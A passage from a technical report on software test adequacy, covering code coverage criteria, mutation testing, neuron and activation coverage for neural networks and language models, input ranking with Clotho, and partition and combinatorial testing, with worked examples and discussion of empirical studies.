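    return result
```

The whole expression after an "if" is a decision, and each yes-or-no item in it is a condition. The first decision here has three conditions and the second has one. The four best-known criteria are:

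- **Statement coverage:** the tests run every statement.
- **Branch coverage:** every decision comes out true in some test and false in another.
- **Path coverage:** the tests follow every route through the code from start to finish. With two decisions in a row, this function has four.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC):** the tests take every branch, and for each condition there are two tests in which changing that condition alone changes the outcome of its decision. (The full definition also requires the tests to use every entry and exit point.)

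Five tests are enough to compare them:

| Test | Owner | Invited | Locked | Notify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | edited |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | refused |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | edited |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | refused |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | refused |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together take every branch. Tests 1 to 4 satisfy MC/DC. Within the first decision, tests 1 and 2 differ only in ownership, tests 2 and 3 only in the invitation, and tests 3 and 4 only in the lock. But none of these four tests combines a refusal with a message, so they miss one path. Tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 cover all four paths but do not include a locked document, so they do not satisfy MC/DC.

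Testing every combination of conditions is stricter, but it takes 2^n tests for a decision with n conditions. That is eight tests for the three conditions here and 1,024 for ten. MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests, which is eleven for ten conditions. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC when testing every combination is impractical. MC/DC is also required for the most critical aircraft software, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

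### A fault that full coverage misses

All five tests give the right result, and together they satisfy all four criteria. The function is still wrong, because it prevents an owner from editing a locked document. The programmer misplaced the brackets in the condition, which should have been "owner or (invited and not locked)".

The tester could also have satisfied MC/DC by replacing test 4 with a repeat of test 1 in which the document is locked, and that test would have failed. One suite that satisfies MC/DC therefore passes while another fails on the same program, so the criterion is not reliable for that program in Goodenough and Gerhart's sense.

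Criterion A subsumes criterion B if every suite that satisfies A also satisfies B. Path coverage and MC/DC each subsume branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage. Neither path coverage nor MC/DC subsumes the other, as the five tests show. A suite that satisfies fewer of these criteria can find more faults, so subsumption does not rank the criteria by how well they find faults. For example, test 1 and the same test with the document locked take only three of the four branches, yet they expose the fault that tests 1 to 5 miss.

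### Loops and unreachable branches

Suppose the function handles a list of requests, one after another. Each request can follow any of four paths, so a list of ten has 4^10 possible paths, or 1,048,576. If the list can have any length, there are infinitely many paths, and no finite suite can achieve path coverage. Zhu and colleagues describe several finite substitutes. One of them, the loop count-K criterion, requires tests that run each loop's body zero times, once, and so on up to K times. A loop that works for K rounds may fail on a later one, so stopping at K is safe only under something like the regularity hypothesis.

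Full branch coverage can be impossible because some branches are unreachable. Suppose that, just before the return, a programmer adds a check that reports an internal error if the result is neither "edited" nor "refused". No input can trigger the error, so branch coverage of the function can never exceed five branches out of six, or 83%. This unreachable branch is obvious, but no algorithm can identify all the unreachable branches in every program. If a line comes straight after a call to some program M, the line is reachable only if M stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether such a line is reachable would solve the halting problem.

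Testers can exclude unreachable statements and branches from what a test suite must cover. Zhu and colleagues point out that some finite suite then always achieves statement or branch coverage, but that a tester may be unable to tell whether a given suite does.

### Mutation score

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite detects deliberate mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on all of them. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original program.

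mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator is hard to determine because some changes have no effect on what the program does. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from 0 in ones and stops when the counter equals 10. Replacing "equals" with "is at least" changes nothing, so no test can kill that mutant. No algorithm can recognise every such case, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants. Large studies often skip this step and treat any mutant that the developers' whole suite fails to kill as equivalent to the original. Inozemtseva and Holmes did this, which removed 35% of the mutants in one of the programs they studied. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computation, because a program of a few hundred lines can have thousands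 of mutants and the suite may have to run on each (Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*).

A high mutation score is evidence about real faults only if tests that catch small artificial changes also catch the mistakes programmers make. The editing function is a counterexample. The tool that Gligoric and colleagues used for C programs changes constants, deletes statements, negates decisions and swaps operators for others of the same kind. Tests 1 to 5 would catch every such change to the function if the tester checks the document and the messages as well as the returned result. But none of these changes moves a bracket, so a perfect score would not have revealed the fault.

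*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) reviews two studies of real faults that appear to conflict. Just and colleagues examined 357 faults in five Java programs and found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting the faults. The correlation remained significant after they controlled for statement coverage. Papadakis and colleagues examined 231 faults of the same kind and found that the correlation became weak or negligible among suites of the same size. There is a similar dispute about coverage.

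### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Adding tests to a suite tends to increase both its coverage and the number of faults it finds, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no value of its own. Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size by comparing suites of equal size. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five Java systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, with 1,000 suites at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed.

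They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was usually low to moderate. Controlling for size lowered τ from at least 0.80 to essentially zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, τ fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter forms of coverage predicted the number of mutants killed no better than statement coverage did. But few of the random suites reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a relationship only at those levels.

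Gligoric and colleagues asked which criterion to use when comparing incomplete suites. Across 26 Java and C programs, branch coverage had an average τ of 0.76 or 0.65, depending on how they chose the suites. If there are no ties, the suite with higher branch coverage killed more mutants in about 88% or 82% of pairs. Covering all paths within each method subsumes branch coverage, but its averages were lower, at 0.69 and 0.59. The influence of suite size varied greatly between programs. In one experiment, for the two large Java programs, the number of tests alone predicted mutation scores about as well as coverage did. For a small program that maintains a search tree, τ was 0.01 for size and 0.77 for branch coverage.

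Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, argue that studies should not hold size fixed in this way. A developer who aims for higher coverage writes more tests, and those tests may be how coverage leads to finding faults. If so, comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. This is a convincing objection to calling size a confounder, but it does not justify a release target such as 80% coverage, since a team can reach 80% with tests that check very little.

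Their statistical objection applies to studies that record only whether a suite found one particular fault. A correlation with a yes-or-no result cannot reach 1. If the measure of adequacy follows a normal distribution, the maximum correlation is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In their data, 23 of the 6,068 tests in one pool reveal a particular fault. A random tenth of that pool finds the fault 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship between adequacy and fault detection would look only moderate. The objection weakens the result of Papadakis and colleagues more than that of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed.

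Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order, kept each test that increased coverage, and stopped when no test could add more. They repeated this 100 times per fault and did the same with mutants. For comparison, they calculated the chance that a random suite of the same size would find the fault. If K of the N tests in the pool reveal it, a random suite of n tests finds it with probability

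p = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. On average, both coverage and mutants selected better suites than chance. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until it ran out of new items, and the best strategy was to use coverage first and mutants afterwards. But suites cut down to the tests needed for full coverage lost much of their ability to find faults. Coverage was thus a useful guide to choosing tests and a poor reason to stop.

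Evidence from software in use is less clear. Tauriainen (2023), in *Correlation of Unit Test Code Coverage with Software Quality*, reviewed 22 studies and found that most reported a correlation, although all those that found none dated from 2014 or later. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and its bugs after release. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, since a popular project may have more reported bugs only because more people use it. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) identifies no earlier large study that tracked the coverage of human-written tests over time.

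### Tests and code written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, suggest that coverage is even less informative when a language model writes the tests for code that may be wrong. They collected 101,123 tests from 11 models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage helped show which models wrote better tests for catching later mistakes when the models saw the corrected code, but it was unreliable when they saw the buggy code and had to expose its bug. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, Zhao and colleagues found little sign that suite size explained the correlations.

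Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had models write both the programs and the tests. They discarded the 59% of faulty programs that almost any test would expose, then kept the hardest fault for each task, leaving 6,066 faults. Suites that reached the highest available branch coverage triggered 39% of these faults, meaning that some test made the program give a wrong output. The figures were 33% for statement coverage and 32% for mutation testing. Yet the suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults, because the expected outputs in the tests were often wrong too. These rates apply to deliberately difficult faults, but the gap between triggering and detecting shows that a suite with high coverage can still miss most of the faults it triggers when its expected outputs are unreliable.

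Across these studies, low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Tests cannot reveal a fault in what a line does if none of them runs it. Even when tests have run every line, they may have missed faults that need a different input to appear, or that produced a wrong output nobody recognised.

### Why one prompt covers a language model

For a language model, even low coverage is rarely available as a warning. Stripped to its essentials, the program that runs a model looks like this:

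```
generate(tokens):
    repeat
        x = convert tokens to numbers
        for each layer:
            x = apply the layer's weights to x
        next = choose a token using x
        add next to tokens
    until next is the end marker or the window is full
    return tokens
```

One ordinary prompt with an answer of several tokens runs every statement and takes both branches of each loop. A second prompt that fills the context window completes MC/DC. The paths through this simplified program differ only in how many tokens the model generates. Real inference code has more branches, but many depend on the hardware, the settings or the length of the text, so a request for a recipe and a request to summarise a contract can run exactly the same lines.

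The difference in behaviour comes from the weights, which are data. The courier could create the same problem by moving all the prices into a table. One lookup would then run all the code, even if every other price in the table were wrong. Replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers would ruin its answers but leave the code unchanged, and a suite could get the same statement coverage on both versions. Some models send each token through only a few of many groups of weights, called experts, but the same code can run whichever experts the model selects. To distinguish such cases, testers have to measure activity inside the network, which the next section covers.

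Code coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around the model, including the tools it can call, the parsers that read its output, and the checks on what it may do. If an assistant summarises the older turns of long conversations, a coverage report after a thousand short test conversations would show that the summarising code had never run. A longer test conversation would run it, but someone would still have to check whether the summary kept the user's earlier instructions.

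The editing function at the start of this section is another such check, and it can be tested completely because its four yes-or-no inputs have only 16 combinations. Testing all 16, with the specification as the oracle, would expose the bug that locks out the owner, however the model called the function.

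## Coverage of a neural network's internal activity

Researchers who wanted an equivalent of branch coverage for neural networks started with neurons. A neuron is a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The result, called its activation, goes to the next layer.

The courier's price list fits into a network with two neurons between the input and the output:

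```
A = max(0, weight − 10)
B = max(0, weight − 11)
charge = 5 + 7A − 7B
```

For parcels up to 10 kilograms, both neurons output 0 and the charge is 5 euros. For heavier parcels, A's output is 1 more than B's, so the charge is 12 euros. The network is correct for every whole number of kilograms.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first coverage measure for neural networks. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t in at least one test, and neuron coverage is the percentage of neurons covered.

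Neuron coverage treats the neurons of a network like the statements of a program. A neuron that outputs zero does not affect later neurons, so a fault that depends on it stays hidden until a test activates that neuron.

Suppose t is 0 and we count only A and B. A parcel of 11 kilograms gives A = 1 and B = 0, which is 50% coverage. A parcel of 12 kilograms gives A = 2 and B = 1, which is 100%. If t is 1, the same 12-kilogram parcel covers only A, and coverage drops to 50%. The tester chooses the threshold without any guidance from the price list.

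Neuron coverage can lead a tester to a fault. The courier's original program, which charged 5 euros only at exactly 10 kilograms, is equivalent to this network with two extra neurons, C = max(0, 10 − weight) and D = max(0, 9 − weight), and 7C − 7D added to the charge. The tests at 10 and 11 kilograms covered every branch of that program and passed. In the network with the extra neurons, they activate only A, so neuron coverage is 25%. Only a parcel lighter than 10 kilograms activates C or D, and every such parcel exposes the fault.

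Tests with full neuron coverage can still miss other faults. If a network's neurons are max(0, weight − 9) and max(0, weight − 10), it wrongly charges 12 euros for a 10-kilogram parcel. Tests at 5 and 12 kilograms reach 100% neuron coverage, but both pass.

Pei and colleagues measured neuron coverage in 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten random inputs ran every line of code in each network but never covered more than about a third of the neurons, with the activation threshold set at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 268-neuron network that read handwritten digits, two images of the same digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. Neuron coverage therefore responds to differences between inputs that code coverage cannot detect.

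Their tool also generated tests by altering an input until several networks trained for the same task disagreed about it. This disagreement gave the tester a partial substitute for an oracle. The tool could also try to activate unused neurons at the same time. In three experiments with digits, adding this coverage goal reduced the total number of disagreements from 2,394 to 2,114, but the generated images became more varied. Pei and colleagues argued that variety matters more because a tool can produce any number of near-identical images that expose the same underlying fault. That is reasonable, but they did not count how many separate faults each method found.

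### Finer measures

A neuron that has been active once may still cause errors at other levels of activation. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, ran the training data through a network and recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. They then defined several criteria, including:

- **k-multisection coverage:** the share of sections that the tests reach when each neuron's recorded range has k equal sections.
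- **Boundary coverage:** the share of boundaries that the tests cross, with two boundaries per neuron, one at each end of its range.
- **Strong activation coverage:** the share of neurons that some test pushes above the top of their range.

If the courier's correct network had been trained on parcels of 1 to 30 kilograms, A's range would be 0 to 20. With k = 10, tests at 5 and 13 kilograms give activations of 0 and 3, which fall in two of A's ten sections. A 40-kilogram parcel crosses A's upper boundary. No parcel can cross the lower boundary of A or B, since neither is ever negative. Boundary coverage of this network therefore cannot exceed 50%, much as an unreachable branch limits branch coverage.

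Criteria can also cover connections between neurons. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes one that resembles MC/DC. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, it requires two tests between which both neurons change sign but no other neuron in the earlier layer does. The paper proves that this criterion is stronger than neuron coverage.

Like path coverage, coverage of neuron combinations requires too many cases to test. A network of 268 neurons has 2^268 patterns of active and inactive neurons, more than 10^80, although many may be unreachable. Ma and colleagues instead counted the patterns formed by the most active neurons in each layer. In ResNet-50, a large image network, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 different patterns, so the count measured little more than the number of images.

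Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how unusual a network's activations are on a test input compared with its activations on training inputs. One version fits a probability density p to the training activations and computes

surprise(x) = −log p(h(x))

where h(x) is the list of activations for input x. Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average relative to the spread of the data. Suppose that a single neuron's training activations follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. An input with activation 16 is three standard deviations away, and its surprise is 4.5 higher than that of an input at the mean, using natural logarithms. To get a coverage figure, testers divide the range of surprise values into intervals and count how many the suite reaches.

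NLC, a measure from 2023, looks at how the activations in a layer vary together. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, describe its core as the sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons in a layer, including each neuron paired with itself:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |E[(nᵢ − E[nᵢ])(nⱼ − E[nⱼ])]|

Here nᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and E is the average over the tests. In the courier's correct network, tests at 12 and 20 kilograms give A the values 2 and 10 and B the values 1 and 9. Each of the four covariances is 16, so the score is 64. Adding a test at 16 kilograms reduces the score to about 43, because each neuron's new activation equals its average and so reduces the spread.

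Adding a test can lower a suite's NLC score, so an adequate suite could become inadequate, which breaks Weyuker's monotonicity axiom. NLC also doesn't measure what share of a fixed list the tests cover. A variant called NLC+ ignores any test that would lower the score, but its result then depends on the order of the tests. With the order 12, 20, 16, it ignores the last test and gives 64, while the order 12, 16, 20 gives 43.

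### Criteria designed for language models

LeCov is a set of nine criteria for language models, in three groups. The attention criteria concern how the model weighs different positions in the text. The feed-forward criteria are closer to neuron coverage, since they concern neurons in the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The uncertainty criteria concern how uncertain the model's output is. Uncertainty is higher when two possible next tokens each have a probability of 50% than when they have probabilities of 99% and 1%.

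LeCov uses its criteria to decide which tests to run first and to guide the generation of new ones, and reports that they helped on three models and four datasets. This is evidence that the criteria are useful for choosing tests. Using them to decide when to stop testing would require a reason to believe that a suite covering the usual patterns of attention and levels of uncertainty has found the important faults. A model can be confidently wrong about one topic and confidently right about another, and an uncertainty criterion would treat both the same way.

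### Early doubts about image networks

Ma and colleagues found in experiments on image networks that coverage rose when they added adversarial inputs, which have small alterations chosen to make the network fail. For LeNet-4, a digit-reading network, one kind of adversarial image raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They therefore suggested that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of detecting defects.

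But the enlarged suite had 20,000 images, twice as many as the original. Differences in suite size also complicate studies of code coverage, and without a comparison suite of 20,000 harmless images, nobody could tell how much of the increase was due to the errors. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also notes that Ma and colleagues used existing adversarial attacks rather than developing a way to generate tests from their criteria. The experiment therefore showed that failures can raise coverage, but not whether generating tests to increase coverage is a good way to find failures.

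Critical studies soon followed, including two from 2019 that Ren and colleagues cite. Dong and colleagues found limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and Li and colleagues warned that structural criteria for networks could be misleading. In later studies, some criteria also correlated poorly with other measures of a network's quality. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states in its review of earlier work that high coverage does not show that a testing approach is effective.

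The courier's networks suggest why. A network can give the right answer on an input that activates a new neuron, and it can give a wrong answer on an input that activates only neurons already covered by earlier tests. Coverage would predict failures well only if new activity and wrong answers usually occurred together.

### Erroneous inputs and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested whether they do in language models. Their six models, all small by the standards of 2026, ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to LLaMA, with 7 billion. Their main results are for BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which represent the standard transformer designs. BERT has only an encoder, which reads a text, Llama-2 has only a decoder, which writes one token at a time, and T5 has both. They used four classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and two generation tasks, translation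 and summarisation.

The seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, NLC, NLC+ and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage measures the share of a network's connections that a statistical test can recover from the activations. With three thresholds for neuron coverage and three values of k for k-multisection coverage, there were 11 configurations per model, or 33 for the three main models.

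A neuron in a transformer has a separate activation for every token, and Ren and colleagues averaged these over the whole text. Averaging makes large models manageable but can hide brief activity. For example, a neuron with an activation of 12.8 on one token of a 128-token text and 0 on all the others averages only 0.1.

For each classification task, they began with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly. They then made two further sets of 5,000 by altering the originals slightly:

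- **Noisy inputs**, on which the model's answer did not change.
- **Erroneous inputs**, on which the alteration made the model's answer wrong.

In one example, the model correctly judges that two questions have different meanings. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its judgment, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" makes it judge the questions equivalent. Ren and colleagues measured coverage for two suites: the originals plus the noisy inputs, and the originals plus the erroneous inputs. Each suite had 10,000 inputs, so size could not explain any difference in coverage.

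| Criterion | BERT-type models: noise / errors | Llama-type models: noise / errors | T5-type models: noise / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 19.3 / 19.8 | 21.6 / 22.1 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 19.4 / 20.1 | 21.8 / 22.6 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

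The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the coverage of the originals. Erroneous inputs and harmless misspellings both raised boundary coverage by about 20 points. Across all configurations, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at only 0.32%. (Another passage of the paper gives 0.28%, and the rounded figures in its table average about 0.23 percentage points.) Some of the differences were statistically significant, including those for strong activation coverage in all three designs. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is far too small to show whether a suite contains failures.

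One result is especially strong evidence against using neuron coverage to decide when to stop testing. At a threshold of 0.25, the original inputs alone gave BERT a coverage that rounds to 100%, and the model had answered all of them correctly. A tester who stops once neuron coverage is full and all tests pass would have stopped there, but slight alterations to those inputs produced thousands of failures.

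The criteria did better at recognising varied suites. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with equally large suites made of slight variations on a small part of them, and with larger suites of such variations. Coverage ranked the three kinds of suite as expected in 26 of the 33 configurations, and in about four-fifths of all cases when the generation tasks were included. They also compared 2,500 inputs from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage ranked these as expected in 30 of the 33 configurations. Most of the exceptions in these two experiments involved NLC and NLC+, or thresholds so low that coverage was already almost complete.

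This could help a tester choose a varied sample from a large pool of unlabelled text. For categories that the tester has already labelled, counting the labels is easier. A varied suite may still leave out an important kind of input. For example, a suite could have a thousand different requests to summarise contracts, but no contract that contains a table.

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of tests. They took 1,000 starting texts, altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, and kept altering any text that increased coverage. Each method produced 10,000 new inputs for classification:

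| Method | Inputs that made the model fail |
|---|---|
| Random alterations | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined method raised the share of failing inputs from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but no comparison in the results produces that figure. The combined method found 29% more failures, which is a useful improvement, although neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than chance. The comparison equalizes the number of inputs but not the computing time. Measuring all three criteria took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for the generation tasks, and that time could have been spent testing more randomly altered inputs.

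### Finding failures sooner

*Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses internal activity for the narrower purpose of ranking one task's inputs so that the likely failures come first. It ranks them before the model has generated any answers. If a company has thousands of inputs for a task such as correcting spelling, and people can check only some of the outputs, they can start with the likely failures.

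It adapts surprise adequacy. A language model's training data is too large and varied to serve as the reference, so Clotho compares each input with inputs that the model is known to handle correctly on the same task. It works as follows:

1. Start with about ten labelled inputs, most of which the model gets right in the majority of ten runs.
2. For each input, take the hidden state, a list of numbers inside the model, at the last input token and about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
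3. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the hidden states of the passing inputs. A mixture can represent several separate groups of easy inputs, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes a single group.
4. Choose ten more inputs for people to label. Half are inputs that could belong to more than one group, and half are far from everything labelled so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are up to 500 labelled inputs, then rank the rest by surprise.

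Yoon and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with clear right answers and three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 500 labelled inputs were 5.4% of the total on average. Clotho ranked a randomly chosen failing input above a randomly chosen passing one about 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the Mahalanobis version. Among the 100 inputs that Clotho ranked highest, about 80 failed, compared with about 39 among 100 chosen at random.

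Hidden states are not available for most commercial models, so Yoon and colleagues also used rankings from the small models to test GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On average, 42.5 of the top 100 inputs failed, compared with 18.7 of 100 chosen at random. The gain varied by task. When they used Mistral's ranking to test GPT-4o mini on JSON repair, the top 500 inputs contained about 8 failures, fewer than the 15 expected by chance.

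Finding more than twice as many failures for the same effort is a large benefit for a team with a limited budget for human checking. Yoon and colleagues also counted failures on unseen inputs, which is more direct evidence than most neuron criteria have. They call Clotho a measure of test adequacy, but in this report's terms it is a guide to choosing tests, not a rule for when to stop testing.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs would fail, and that a ranking places 60 of them among the first 100. A tester who runs those first 100 inputs finds 60 failures instead of the 10 expected from random choice. But 40 failures remain among the other 900 inputs, and the tester cannot learn that number from the ranking or the 60 failures. Even if the top-ranked inputs all passed, that would be reassuring only if the tester knew that failures rarely rank low. This is a test hypothesis, and Clotho's results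 show that it is often false. The ranking also covers only inputs that somebody has already collected.

Choosing likely failures also makes the failure count harder to interpret. The 42.5% failure rate describes only the top 100. The random sample, which found fewer failures, gives a better estimate of how often the commercial models fail on the task as a whole.

### Activations and requirements

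A stopping rule based on activations would need a link between the activations on its list and the behaviour that the specification requires. Programmers often provide such a link in ordinary code. For example, the editing function has the condition "not locked" because the specification includes a requirement about locked documents, and a reviewer can read the condition and ask whether a test has covered that requirement.

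Training does not label neurons in this way. Pei and colleagues illustrate their measure with neurons that detect noses or wheels, but add that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature. Even in the courier's correct network, where each neuron's role is clear, the rule for light parcels applies when both neurons are inactive, so a single test at 12 kilograms gives 100% neuron coverage without testing that rule.

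Coverage can also change when behaviour does not. Suppose we multiply neuron A by ten and divide its weight in the final sum by ten:

```
A = 10 × max(0, weight − 10)
B = max(0, weight − 11)
charge = 5 + 0.7A − 7B
```

Every charge is the same as before, so the network meets the same requirements. But at a threshold of 5, a 12-kilogram parcel, which used to cover neither neuron, now covers A. Scaling the activations to a common range removes this problem, but there are many other ways to build the same function from different neurons. Code coverage also differs between equivalent programs, though the programmer's choice of branches has at least some connection with the task.

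Whole patterns of activity might correspond to requirements better than single neurons do. Yoon and colleagues found that hidden states contained information about success, but this information depended on the task. When they analysed the hidden states for spelling inputs using dimensions derived from passing spelling inputs, the separation between passing and failing inputs scored 0.736, with higher scores meaning clearer separation. The score fell to 0.314 when they used dimensions derived from classifying news topics. They also had to label outputs as right or wrong before they could find the regions associated with passing, so the requirements came from outside the network.

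If researchers found a pattern of activations that reliably appears when a model has registered a user's instruction, such as a request that nobody alter clause 4, testers could check whether their suite ever produces that pattern. They would still have to check whether the model left clause 4 alone, since it could register the instruction and then fail to follow it. Someone would also first have to put "follow earlier instructions about particular clauses" on the list of things to test, because no measurement of activations has yet been able to add such an item.

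## Coverage of requirements and kinds of input

Testers can also write the list of items to cover using the system's specification or the kinds of input users send, without access to its code or weights. The oldest such method is partition testing, where the tester divides the input domain into cells and tests at least one input from each.

### Does dividing the inputs help?

One test per cell is enough only if the inputs in each cell all succeed or all fail, an assumption called the uniformity hypothesis. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such cells homogeneous and explain why a tester cannot count on having them. Suppose we group the courier's parcels by the charge the price list requires, and split each group by the charge the program returns. For the original faulty program, this gives three cells: 1 to 9 kilograms (5 euros required, 12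 charged), 10 kilograms (5 required and charged), and 11 kilograms or more (12 required and charged). All three are homogeneous, so one test from each would settle whether the program is correct. But a tester can draw these cells only after finding out whether the program ever charges the wrong amount, which is what the tests were meant to establish.

Real cells usually mix successes and failures, so it is fair to ask whether they beat picking inputs at random. If a share θ of the domain fails, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

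1 − (1 − θ)^n

If cell i has a failing share θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

Take the courier who refuses parcels over 30 kilograms, with one cell for the 10 light weights and one for the 20 heavy ones. The two programs below each get 9 of the 30 weights wrong:

| Fault | 2 random tests | 1 light, 1 heavy | 3 random tests | 1 light, 2 heavy |
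|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharges from 1 to 9 kg | 51% | 90% | 66% | 90% |
| Undercharges from 22 to 30 kg | 51% | 45% | 66% | 70% |

With one test per cell, partition testing does much better on the first fault and slightly worse on the second, because the heavy cell is twice as large but gets no more tests. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests. The chance that partition testing misses every failure is then a product of terms with a fixed average. Such a product is largest when the terms are equal, and in that case the two methods tie. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, extend the guarantee to cells of different sizes if each receives tests in proportion to its size, as in the last column.

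Even with the guarantee against a loss, the gain may be small. In simulations from 1984, Duran and Ntafos found only a marginal advantage for partition testing and suggested that random testing could take less effort per fault found. Hamlet and Taylor got a similar result and concluded that cells are most valuable when testers draw them narrowly around failures they have reason to expect. They also concluded that a few passing tests, however clever, add little confidence in the program.

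Applying these results to language models takes two adjustments. Uniformly random text is gibberish, so the random tests have to be drawn from another source, such as a log of real requests. Identical inputs can also give different outputs, as Dobslaw and colleagues stress, so even a cell with a single input may not be homogeneous. The formulas still work if θ is the chance that one run on one randomly chosen input fails.

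### Combinations of features

Some failures appear only when two features of an input occur together. An assistant might summarise contracts well and handle tables well, but drop the payment table when it summarises a contract. Suppose a tester describes requests by ten features, such as document type, language, length and kind of edit, with four values each. That gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is too many to test if people must read the answers.

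Combinatorial testing covers only the small combinations. A suite has t-way coverage if, for every choice of t features, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten features and 16 pairs of values for each choice, so two-way coverage has 45 × 16 = 720 items. Each test exercises 45 of them at once, which is why a few dozen tests are enough. One way to do it takes 28:

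1. Start with a standard table of 16 tests for five four-valued features, in which every pair of values appears exactly once.
2. Use each row twice, once for features 1 to 5 and again for features 6 to 10. These 16 tests cover every pair except some between a feature and its copy (1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on), which so far always have equal values.
3. Add 12 tests in which the first five features all have one value and the last five all have another, one test for each ordered pair of different values.

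These 28 tests leave most combinations of three or more factors untried. They can cover at most 3,360 of the 7,680 three-way combinations, or 44%. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors.

There is evidence for this assumption in ordinary software. In the early 2000s, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, examined failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. One or two factors triggered most of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. That supports two-way testing as a way to find faults with few tests, but a tester relying on the limit of six would need at least 4^6, or 4,096, tests for the ten features.

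There seems to be no comparable count for language models, although *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers now use the method on them. The NIST result may not carry over. A condition in a program usually mentions only a few variables, whereas a model's answer can depend on any word of its input. Each combination of features also describes a cell with countless possible texts, so even a suite that tried all 1,048,576 combinations would rely on uniformity within each one. (Some failures depend on a single value, which matters for the section on failure rates.)

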